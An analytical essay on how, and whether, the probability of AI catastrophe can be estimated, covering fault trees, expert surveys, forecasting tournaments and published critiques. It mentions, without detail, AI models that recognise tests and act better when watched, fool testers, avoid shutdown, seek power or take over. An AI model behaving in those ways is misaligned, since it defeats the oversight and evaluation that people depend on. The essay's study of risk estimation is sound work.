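Past inventions are reassuring, but hardly any could make plans or act on their own. Even if AI is comparable to them, 100 harmless inventions would rule out only a risk above about 3% per invention.

Alexander's second class runs from *Australopithecus* through *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus* and beyond. It includes what worries people about AI, the arrival of a more intelligent newcomer. His claim that each successor wiped out its predecessor is doubtful, because some of these species may have evolved into the next one. Also, none of them designed its successor or could test it first. Alexander did not offer the 100% as a serious estimate. He borrowed the name "reference class tennis" for this exchange of base rates, and said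 that each side still has to argue that its class is better.

The third class is behind some of the scepticism in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two people who have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of catastrophe. They have learned to examine each step on the way to a predicted disaster, which is a good habit. But failed predictions of extinction are nearly worthless as a base rate, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Warnings of smaller catastrophes have sometimes come true. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank, cited in Narayanan and Kapoor's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and Covid-19 followed.

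To choose between these classes, a forecaster would have to know what makes a newcomer dangerous. The extinct species are relevant if the danger comes from intelligence, and most inventions are poor comparisons if it comes from a lack of human control. The choice therefore depends on how the catastrophe would happen, and someone who understood that well enough might be able to calculate the risk directly.

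### Why there is no fault tree for AI

Engineers calculate the risk of a nuclear accident with a fault tree, a diagram that traces the accident back to combinations of smaller failures. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once every 20 years on average, and each of its two backup generators fails to start 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all power in a given year is

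0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00002,

or once in 50,000 years. The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If there is also a 0.2% chance that something such as a flood disables both generators when the reactor needs them, the figure rises to about once in 8,000 years. The tsunami at Fukushima in 2011 disabled backup generators in this way. Still, engineers can start a generator thousands of times and record how often it fails, so most of the numbers in the tree rest on measurements.

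A similar tree for AI might have five steps: training produces a dangerous aim, tests miss it, the system gains enough access to act on it, nobody stops the system in time, and the damage is permanent. Nobody has measured the rate of any of these steps for this kind of system. No tested theory connects a training method to the aims it produces, or a system's aims to what would happen to humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that no standard method exists for calculating p(doom), the informal name for the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe.

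Multiplying guesses makes the uncertainty worse. If each of the five steps could have a probability anywhere between 5% and 50%, the product could be anywhere between 3 in 10 million and 3 in 100. The blogger titotal warns in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that multiplying can also mislead when the steps depend on each other. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming that he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won, and the stages were probably not independent, because some of the same strengths helped him survive both the earlier and later ones. The steps for AI could be linked too, since a system able to fool its testers might also be good at avoiding shutdown.

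The five steps also describe only one route to catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking an essential step can make one route less likely, but any claim about the overall risk must also consider the other routes and the weaknesses they share. They describe much of the danger as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, and write it as a subtraction. But they accept that the two quantities have no agreed unit, so the subtraction is only a way of thinking. They do not estimate a probability of extinction.

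Experts can get a calculation badly wrong even when they understand most of the science. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. In a fault tree, such errors can matter more than the risk it describes. Suppose a model gives a risk of disaster of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the risk is actually 10%. The total risk is then about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is wrong. Someone has to estimate that 1% by judgment, because no model can supply it.

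### Obstacles that better measurement might not remove

A probability calculation starts with a list of possible outcomes. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue that the uncertainty about advanced AI is deeper, because nobody can list all the outcomes either. Regulators assessing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to detect it, whereas no comparable list of outcomes exists for AI. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

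A forecaster could add "something nobody has thought of" to the list, but would have no evidence of how likely it was. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want to shrink the unknown part by writing detailed disaster scenarios and asking insurance underwriters to estimate the probability and cost of each. Writing the scenarios should help people notice dangers they had overlooked. The US government already uses scenarios to estimate the cost of terrorism, and has asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. Insurers can base that estimate on what buildings in Atlanta are worth, but an underwriter's probability for an unprecedented AI disaster would still be a judgement.

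An AI model is also harder to test than a generator, which starts or fails the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so its measured failure rate can't simply go into the tree.

Forecasts can also change the outcome. If a forecast of 20% frightens companies into precautions that cut the risk to 2%, it is unclear which figure was right, and the absence of a disaster wouldn't settle it. Forecasters usually avoid this problem with asteroids by giving the risk if nobody intervenes. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay on such forecasts pointed out that this doesn't work for AI, because if people did nothing, there would be no AI and no risk. It is also hard to imagine companies building AI without any work on safety, because customers want products that do as they're told. A forecast for AI therefore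 includes a guess about how people will respond to forecasts.

Extinction poses a further difficulty because only survivors can look back. If 1,000 civilisations each faced a 90% risk of extinction and another 1,000 each faced a 1% risk, about 100 of the first group and 990 of the second would survive, all with the same clean record. A survivor who knew these numbers could conclude that it probably belonged to the safer group. People on Earth don't know how many civilisations of either kind there are, and philosophers disagree about how much anyone can infer from their own existence.

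Some have nevertheless tried to predict humanity's future from their own place in the order of births. If about 100 billion people have lived so far, one version of the argument gives a 95% chance that fewer than 2 trillion people will ever live. But this too depends on the reference class. According to *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), counting all mammals or all animals gives a person a much later place in the order, and so a more optimistic forecast for that larger class. The paper also shows how misleading a single case can be. A person who knew only that they were born in Monaco, and had no prior idea of any country's size, would conclude with 75% probability that Monaco had more people than the United States.

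Survivorship bias matters less for AI than it may seem. A simpler explanation for the lack of an AI catastrophe so far is that no system has been capable of causing one. And if people survived a loss of control, they could still count it.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024 and reissued it in October 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, when a researcher's resignation from Anthropic led millions of people to learn that experts put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more.

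Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a government must give people reasons when it restricts what they may do, since people can't ignore a restriction as they can a tip on a horse race. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

*Induction*, or reasoning from past cases, works very well for coin tosses and well enough for car accidents. It is less reliable for political events. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggests that a Greek exit could be grouped with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is much less like anything on record. They argue that animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution provide no information about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

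*Deduction* means calculating from a model. Scientists can use records of thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often large ones should occur, and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. These calculations work because the system is purely physical. Even for asteroids, titotal notes, nobody can reliably estimate whether people would manage to deflect one. Models of AI progress often assume that to match a human brain, a machine needs about as much computation as the brain does. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much shakier than those about asteroids. It is also not relevant to loss of control.

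That leaves *subjective probability*, the forecaster's own judgement. Such judgements about AI differ by orders of magnitude, but a forecaster with a good record on other questions might still deserve trust. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a record can't justify trust in forecasts of very rare events. Two forecasters predict a long series of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. This affects only about one event in a hundred, and the penalty is tiny. The Brier score, for example, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Giving 1% to an event with a true probability of 0.1% costs on average only

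(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081.

They calculate that this score would require about a trillion forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better. The logarithmic score, another common measure, would require about a hundred million. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

This argument is convincing for very small probabilities, but many of the figures for AI are 10% or more, and errors in probabilities that large are easier to detect. If someone gave 10% to each of 100 independent events and none of them happened, we would have good reason to stop trusting their forecasts. But it is hard to find 100 events that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the objection to the larger figures is again the missing reference class.

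Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the figures are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or to take up forecasting. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive and leave them out. They justify this by arguing that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom carries the burden of proof. That may be a reasonable rule for policy, but it isn't evidence that the true risk is low.

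### Replies to the argument

Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that people make useful forecasts of unique events all the time. He gives the example of Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. When they give events a probability of 17%, about 17% of those events happen, and an oil trader who used their figures would do better than one who guessed. No earlier event was quite like Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but before it happened, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December and about 70% on 11 February.

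These cases show that a unique event can have a useful probability. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander on that principle, but they object that forecasts of an AI catastrophe are too poorly founded for governments to use. Samotsvety can learn from feedback on hundreds of political questions, but no one has had any on AI catastrophes. Alexander accepts that probabilities about AI deserve less confidence than those about politics, but he still thinks a number is the best way to state a tentative opinion.

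His reason is that people who refuse to give a number still have to use words that imply one. If an expert calls a Mars landing by 2050 "unlikely", a space agency can't tell whether she means 5% or 25%, and it might plan differently for each. Someone who rejects a safeguard because the risk is too small also implies a number. If the safeguard would be worthwhile at a risk of 1%, that person must think the risk is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied that if nobody can forecast this risk, they can't be confident about that either. The reader has a point, because saying that restrictions would probably increase the risk is also a claim about probabilities.

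Stating the hidden number makes it easier to criticise, but no more accurate. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and has to estimate the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. He says 5%, because he thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't happen. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his modesty has led him to a figure about 700 times too high.

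Alexander goes too far when he says that a person with no knowledge should answer 50%. Extinction, permanent disempowerment without extinction, and neither of these can't each have a probability of 50%, so the answer would depend on which question came first. He adds that nobody is in this position, since we know, for instance, that most technologies don't destroy the world and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. People who share this sensible starting point can still reach very different numbers. Alexander gave 33% for human extinction by AI in one essay and 20% in the other.

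The last reply is that uncertainty is no reason for inaction. The economist Tyler Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology and that existential risk from AI is only one distant possibility among many. He concluded that people should go ahead. Alexander called this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". If a 100-mile-long alien starship approached Earth, he wrote, nobody would know what to expect, but nobody would infer that it was safe. Nor could anyone lower the probability of danger to 1% by listing 99 other things the aliens might want. The philosopher Chappell (2026) argues in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* that uncertainty calls for caution and research when the stakes are this high.

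This reply works against Cowen, but not against Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to take measures that would make sense across a wide range of risks. Chappell's argument gives a reason to take some precautions but doesn't show how much we should give up for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no current percentage for AI catastrophe has the kind of support that an insurer or an astronomer could offer, and a government should not present one as if it did. But an estimate can still be reasonable without that support, as their critics rightly argue, and a poorly known risk is not necessarily a small one. It is still disputed whether a well-informed person's estimate about AI is much better than a guess, and there is no track record on similar questions to help settle this.

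### What smaller incidents could add

Some parts of the calculation could improve. If companies reported every serious unsanctioned action by their agents, along with the number of runs without one, outsiders could calculate a rate and see how it changed from one model to the next. Researchers could also plant a known fault in a model and measure how often testers found it. That would give a figure for one step of the fault tree, at least for faults of that kind.

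Extending such figures to catastrophe can go wrong even with much better data, as titotal shows. Researchers collected data on over 13,000 terrorist attacks across 50 years and found a regular pattern in which deadlier attacks were rarer. Simply extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of human extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years.

titotal advises against taking this number very seriously. The pattern held over a roughly thousandfold range of death tolls, and the calculation extends it over a further ten-millionfold range. A slight downward curve in the trend could make the answer 1,000 times smaller or more. The slope also changed over the 50 years, with an exponent that varied between 1.5 and 3. Over a ten-millionfold range, that difference alone changes the result by a factor of about 30 billion.

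For AI, there are far fewer deaths to count, and they involve current systems rather than the more capable ones people worry about. Unauthorized actions are more common than deaths, but most recorded cases happened in tests, and nobody knows what share could grow into something worse. A fall in reported incidents could mean either that agents were behaving better or that they had become harder to catch.

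## Where do the percentages that experts quote come from?

People estimate the probability of AI catastrophe mainly by surveying researchers, holding forecasting tournaments, multiplying guessed probabilities for the steps towards disaster, or just saying what they believe. Every result is a degree of belief. Each method has its own faults, and "catastrophe" often means something different from one figure to the next.

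### Surveys of AI researchers

When a newspaper reports what "AI researchers" think the risk is, the figure often comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the field since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the group's latest results, published in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. In December 2024 AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

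The most quoted survey question asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces this wording from the 2023 round. In the latest round, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

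This version of the question has no deadline and combines extinction and permanent disempowerment into one outcome. A respondent who answers 10% could mean 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse.

The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% about 14 months later, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump when hardly anyone has changed their mind. If 51 people out of 100 say 5% and 49 say 10%, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if two of the 51 switch to 10%. AI Impacts' median only just reaches 10%, because 51% of respondents answered 10% or above.

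Nine out of ten people ignored the invitation. If they would have answered 5% on average, the mean for everyone AI Impacts invited would be

0.1 × 18.3% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.3%.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring. But organisers can't check whether worry about AI affected who replied, because they don't know how worried the non-respondents are. AI Impacts also thinks it has too few respondents from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it drew on.

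Wording can change the answers a lot. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2098 as the year when machines could take over every occupation. It is hard to see why the second would come 56 years after the first, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions an earlier gap of more than 69 years. The answers about catastrophe seem steadier. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, quotes the finding that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents in 2023 put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, depending on the wording. Felton also mislabels the 5% median as the mean, which was about three times as high.

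Who answers matters even more. The organisers of a public event on existential risk at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5% before the event. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, so this figure can't be taken as the average person's view.

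Researchers can give a high probability of extinction and still worry more about other harms. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Among AI Impacts' respondents, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

AI Impacts' main question also doesn't mention self-programming. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews did ask about it in October 2026. Of 103 researchers, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. These shares shouldn't be read as the probability of a disaster, because a major risk may not lead to one. The respondents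 also can't all have had the same thing in mind, since 26.2% thought recursive self-improvement already existed.

### Why the experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated why experts' estimates differ. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 answered. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that future systems won't have their own goals, that people can always switch off a badly behaved system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The rest saw future AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge on their own.

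The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (The paper's summary gives the share who had heard of it as just 21%, but its table shows that 37% knew at least a little about it.) Field suggests that safety advocates should start by explaining the basic concepts.

That might help, but sceptics wouldn't necessarily start worrying if they read more. People who already worry have more reason to read about the subject, so the causation could run the other way. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

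Experts' views also seem to depend on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. Company researchers could be better informed because they see unreleased models, but they could also be too ready to believe in the technology because they have chosen to work on something they expect to be enormously important.

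### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on surveys by giving people background material, time, and opponents to argue with. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with subject experts and superforecasters, people with very good records on mostly short-term questions. Their median estimates of the probability of human extinction caused by AI were as follows.

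| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure for 2100 is 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Neither figure is a consensus, because estimates vary far more within each group than between the two. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered, the highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding those who said zero. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty.

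The Institute also tested how much the form of the question affected the public's answers. When it asked for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 1.5 million times smaller. Because the Institute changed both things at once, the examples may have mattered as much as the switch to odds. Someone who thinks in whole percentages and finds extinction very unlikely has few answers to choose from below 1%. Experts are probably harder to sway than the public, but they also have to turn a vague sense of "very unlikely" into a number.

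In a later exercise, the Institute had a group of sceptics, whose median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1%, discuss the subject at length with a concerned group, whose median was 25%. Neither group moved much. By Bayes' rule, a sceptic who starts at 0.1% needs evidence 333 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't to reach 25%. The sceptics evidently saw no evidence that strong in the discussion. The disagreement therefore probably comes more from different starting points and different views of what counts as evidence than from facts that one group had missed.

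Skilled forecasters sometimes give high numbers. The Irish Times reports that in 2023 a group of nine put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. Their forecast extends a century beyond the tournament's, but the extra time alone would hardly explain the difference between the two estimates.

The newest exercise uses AI systems instead of human forecasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes this exercise, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which covers disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The AI systems estimated the chance of AI causing a disaster of the largest size at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

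Harford sees an advantage in forecasting the smaller losses, because people can observe those and may learn something about the larger ones from them. But the method relies on language models, which learn from human writing that includes many earlier estimates, so their forecasts are not independent of the human ones. If AI systems might hide something, their answers about how dangerous AI is may also be unreliable.

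### Multiplying the steps

Two years before his report on scheming, Carlsmith split an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People become able to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act towards goals | 0.65 |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 0.80 |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 0.40 |
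| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 0.65 |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 |

The product is 0.051, or about 5%. Taking the first step for granted removes the 0.65 and raises the answer to about 8%. So two people who agree on the probability of every step can still quote different figures if only one of them assumes the technology will arrive. The final outcome is the permanent loss of human power, which need not involve extinction.

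Carlsmith's method makes it easy to see where two people disagree, but its answer is very sensitive to the inputs. If each of the six steps has a probability of 0.9, the product is 53%. If each has a probability of 0.5, it is 1.6%. Many people would struggle to say whether "fairly likely" means 0.5 or 0.9, and over six steps that choice changes the result by a factor of 34. The number of steps also matters: twelve steps at 0.9 give only 28%.

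Carlsmith later raised his own figure to about 10%, apparently without publishing which steps had changed. Reviewers of his report looked at the same six steps, but Thorstad gave 0.00002% and Soares gave more than 77%.

The health economist Alex Bates objected to the use of a single number for each step. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, he surveyed 42 people from the community that worries about AI risk, asking about much the same steps but on the assumption that someone does build human-level AI. Multiplying their average answers gave 18.7%, and when he asked them directly for the overall risk, the average was 23.2%. He then treated each step as a range of possible values, and his best estimate fell to 1.6%. (It matches the result of six steps at 0.5 only by coincidence.)

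As a smaller example, suppose a disaster requires two steps, and the chance of each is either 10% or 90%, but we have no idea which. That leaves four equally likely cases, with risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The risk is below 10% in three of them, because one unlikely step is enough to keep it low. Yet the average risk is 25%, the same as if each step had a 50% chance.

If the steps are separate, Bates therefore has a good argument that we probably live in a low-risk world. His argument does much less to lower the overall risk we should expect, because the average still includes the dangerous worlds. In the example, the average across all four worlds is 25%. If one unknown fact determined how likely both steps were, only the 1% and 81% worlds would remain, and the average would rise to 41%. For AI, such a fact might be whether today's training methods produce dangerous aims.

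Bates admits that some respondents to his survey misunderstood what they were supposed to assume, and that respondents didn't all mean the same thing by "alignment". He also doesn't regard 1.6% as negligible. He writes that he would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if the operation carried that risk of killing him.

### What individual experts said in late 2026

People simply stated most of the figures that reached the public in autumn 2026, without using any of these methods. Harford quotes a post by Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, and an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds figures from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI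 Foundation, gave his figure in the Hinton Lectures that November.

| Who | Where | Figure | Outcome | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Post on X, September | Over 10% | All humans killed | Ten years | None stated |
| Irving | Interview | About 50% | Human extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Williams | News report, 11 September | 70% | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
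| Christiano | Lecture, November | About 50% | AI takeover | None stated | Fastest possible development |
| Hinton | BBC interview | 10% "not unreasonable" | "P(doom)" | None stated | None stated |

It makes little sense to rank these people by how worried they are. Williams' 70% applies only if there is no regulation or slowdown, and it became public through a report on a cryptocurrency news site. If he thought there was a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would cut the risk to 10%, his overall figure would be 40%. Irving might hold a similar view of the next three years but have had a longer period in mind.

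Hubinger wrote his post after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Hubinger also called the risk from present models low. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* kept his ten-year horizon, but The Irish Times applied the 10% to 2030. The shorter period more than doubles the annual risk, because 10% spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, while over four years it is about 2.6% a year.

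Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, as people do now. Anyone who tried to stop them would have as little effect as one person fighting the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover could leave survivors. If half of all takeovers ended in extinction, his 50% for takeover would mean 25% for extinction. His figure also assumes no significant extra precautions, and people can easily leave out that condition when they repeat it. Rob Wiblin, who introduces the lectures, first says the risk may be as high as 50% without such precautions, and a little later talks of driving it down "from 50%".

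Christiano calls the risk of a takeover within three years "high" but doesn't give a number. He was more specific on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, which thezvi (2026) summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, which is a forecast about ability, not harm.

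Vague language causes the same trouble. In an exchange that thezvi reprints, the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote in November that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence.

Personal figures also reach the public selectively. A prediction of 99% makes a better headline than one of 2%, and someone who declines to give a number doesn't appear in the list. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%, whereas Field gives it as 99%. The lower figure leaves humanity a hundred times as much chance of escaping, though the two sound alike. At the other extreme, Axios quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers doom much less likely than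 a nuclear holocaust.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that some forecasts may be partly a marketing strategy. In her book on prophecy, she argues that we can't learn much about the world from predictions that vary so widely. Marketing might explain a warning from a company's chief executive, but it is a less likely explanation for warnings from people who resign or call for a slowdown. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. She may be right, but her view is itself a judgement about how large the risk is.

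Several of the experts largely agree with their critics about where the numbers come from. Hinton told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Axios reports that he told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is making a wild guess from gut feeling, and it gives his own figure as 10% to 20%. Christiano said he knew of no quantitative model or reference class that could show whether the chance of a takeover was 10% or 50%. They still give numbers because they want people to know roughly how worried they are.

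### The forecasters' record on AI progress

Philip Tetlock usually tests forecasters by asking a precise question with a deadline and waiting for the outcome. Harford points out that this doesn't work well for the question of whether everyone will die. But many of the people who estimate this risk have also predicted how fast AI would improve, and some of those predictions can now be checked.

Most of the forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025.

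In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for machines that beat people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2042 in the latest. Good forecasters revise their dates in both directions, because they can't know whether the next piece of news will support an earlier or a later date. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the earlier forecasts gave too little weight to fast progress, though nobody can score these forecasts until such machines exist.

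Even people known for expecting fast progress had to adjust their forecasts. According to thezvi, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team behind *AI 2027*, had given about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that AI development has since shown. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland moved his median date for an AI system that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Christiano said on the podcast that his most obvious mistake was expecting slower progress. One surprise at 4% is not damning, since events given that probability should happen about one time in 25, but all three forecasters expected slower progress than occurred.

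Even a checkable forecast needs careful wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes its regular panel of experts and forecasters, which should build up a longer record. One question asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, and the Institute at first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. Comments under its *Introducing LEAP* explain the mistake, which the Institute has since corrected. If every panelist were sure that 23 out of 100 colleagues would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, even though they would all be sure that most of the panel would disagree.

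A good record of predicting AI progress doesn't validate a forecast of catastrophe, because catastrophe also depends on what very capable systems would do. Suppose a sceptic gives a 20% chance that superhuman AI arrives this century and a 2% chance that it would then kill everyone. The product is 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. If the sceptic learns that superhuman AI is certain to arrive, the figure rises to 2%. To reach 25%, the sceptic would also have to raise the 2% estimate, and a machine's success in a mathematics competition is little reason to do that.

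People who foresaw rapid progress have earned some trust in their forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do. They have no comparable record on whether training gives capable systems dangerous aims, or on whether people would stop such systems in time. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook comes closer to the subject, because its smaller disasters involve AI causing harm. But even if a forecaster did well on disasters that kill a thousand people, readers would have to assume that this skill extends to one about 800,000 times as deadly.

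## How can one reason and decide without a reliable probability?

A government without a reliable probability still has to decide whether to restrict AI development, and leaving things as they are is one of its options. It can describe its ignorance in more detail than a single percentage allows, or use a decision rule that doesn't require an exact probability. It can also work out how high the probability would have to be to change the decision.

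### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. What can you say about the probability of rolling a star?

- At least one side in six has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. Lohn calls this *belief*.
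- At least two sides have no star, so the chance could be as high as 4/6. He calls this *plausibility*.
- One in three of the sides you have seen has a star. If the others are similar, the *probability* is 1/3.

Belief here means the strength of the evidence for something, not how convinced anyone feels. For AI, Lohn writes three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. The die would be [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is whatever remains after subtracting the second from 1. He calculates the probability from the evidence alone:

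probability = certainty of catastrophe ÷ (certainty of catastrophe + certainty of no catastrophe).

Two experts who both put the risk at 25% can therefore mean very different things.

| Certainty of catastrophe, of none, and ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert with no ignorance thinks that only chance remains, so more research would be pointless. An expert with 99.6% ignorance has hardly any evidence, and the little there is favors no catastrophe over catastrophe by three to one. More research might completely change this expert's estimate.

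Lohn applies this to the sceptics and the concerned group who gave 0.1% and 25% in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise. If the sceptics meant [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group meant [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], both saw equally little evidence for catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it. This is just a possibility, because nobody asked them. Lohn wants policymakers to also ask experts how strong the evidence is that an event will happen, and how strong it is that the event won't.

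These are good questions, but the answers are hard to convert into a probability. Lohn's formula leaves out ignorance, so an expert with a little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, [0.2, 0, 0.8], is assigned a probability of 100%, which is absurd for someone who admits to knowing so little.

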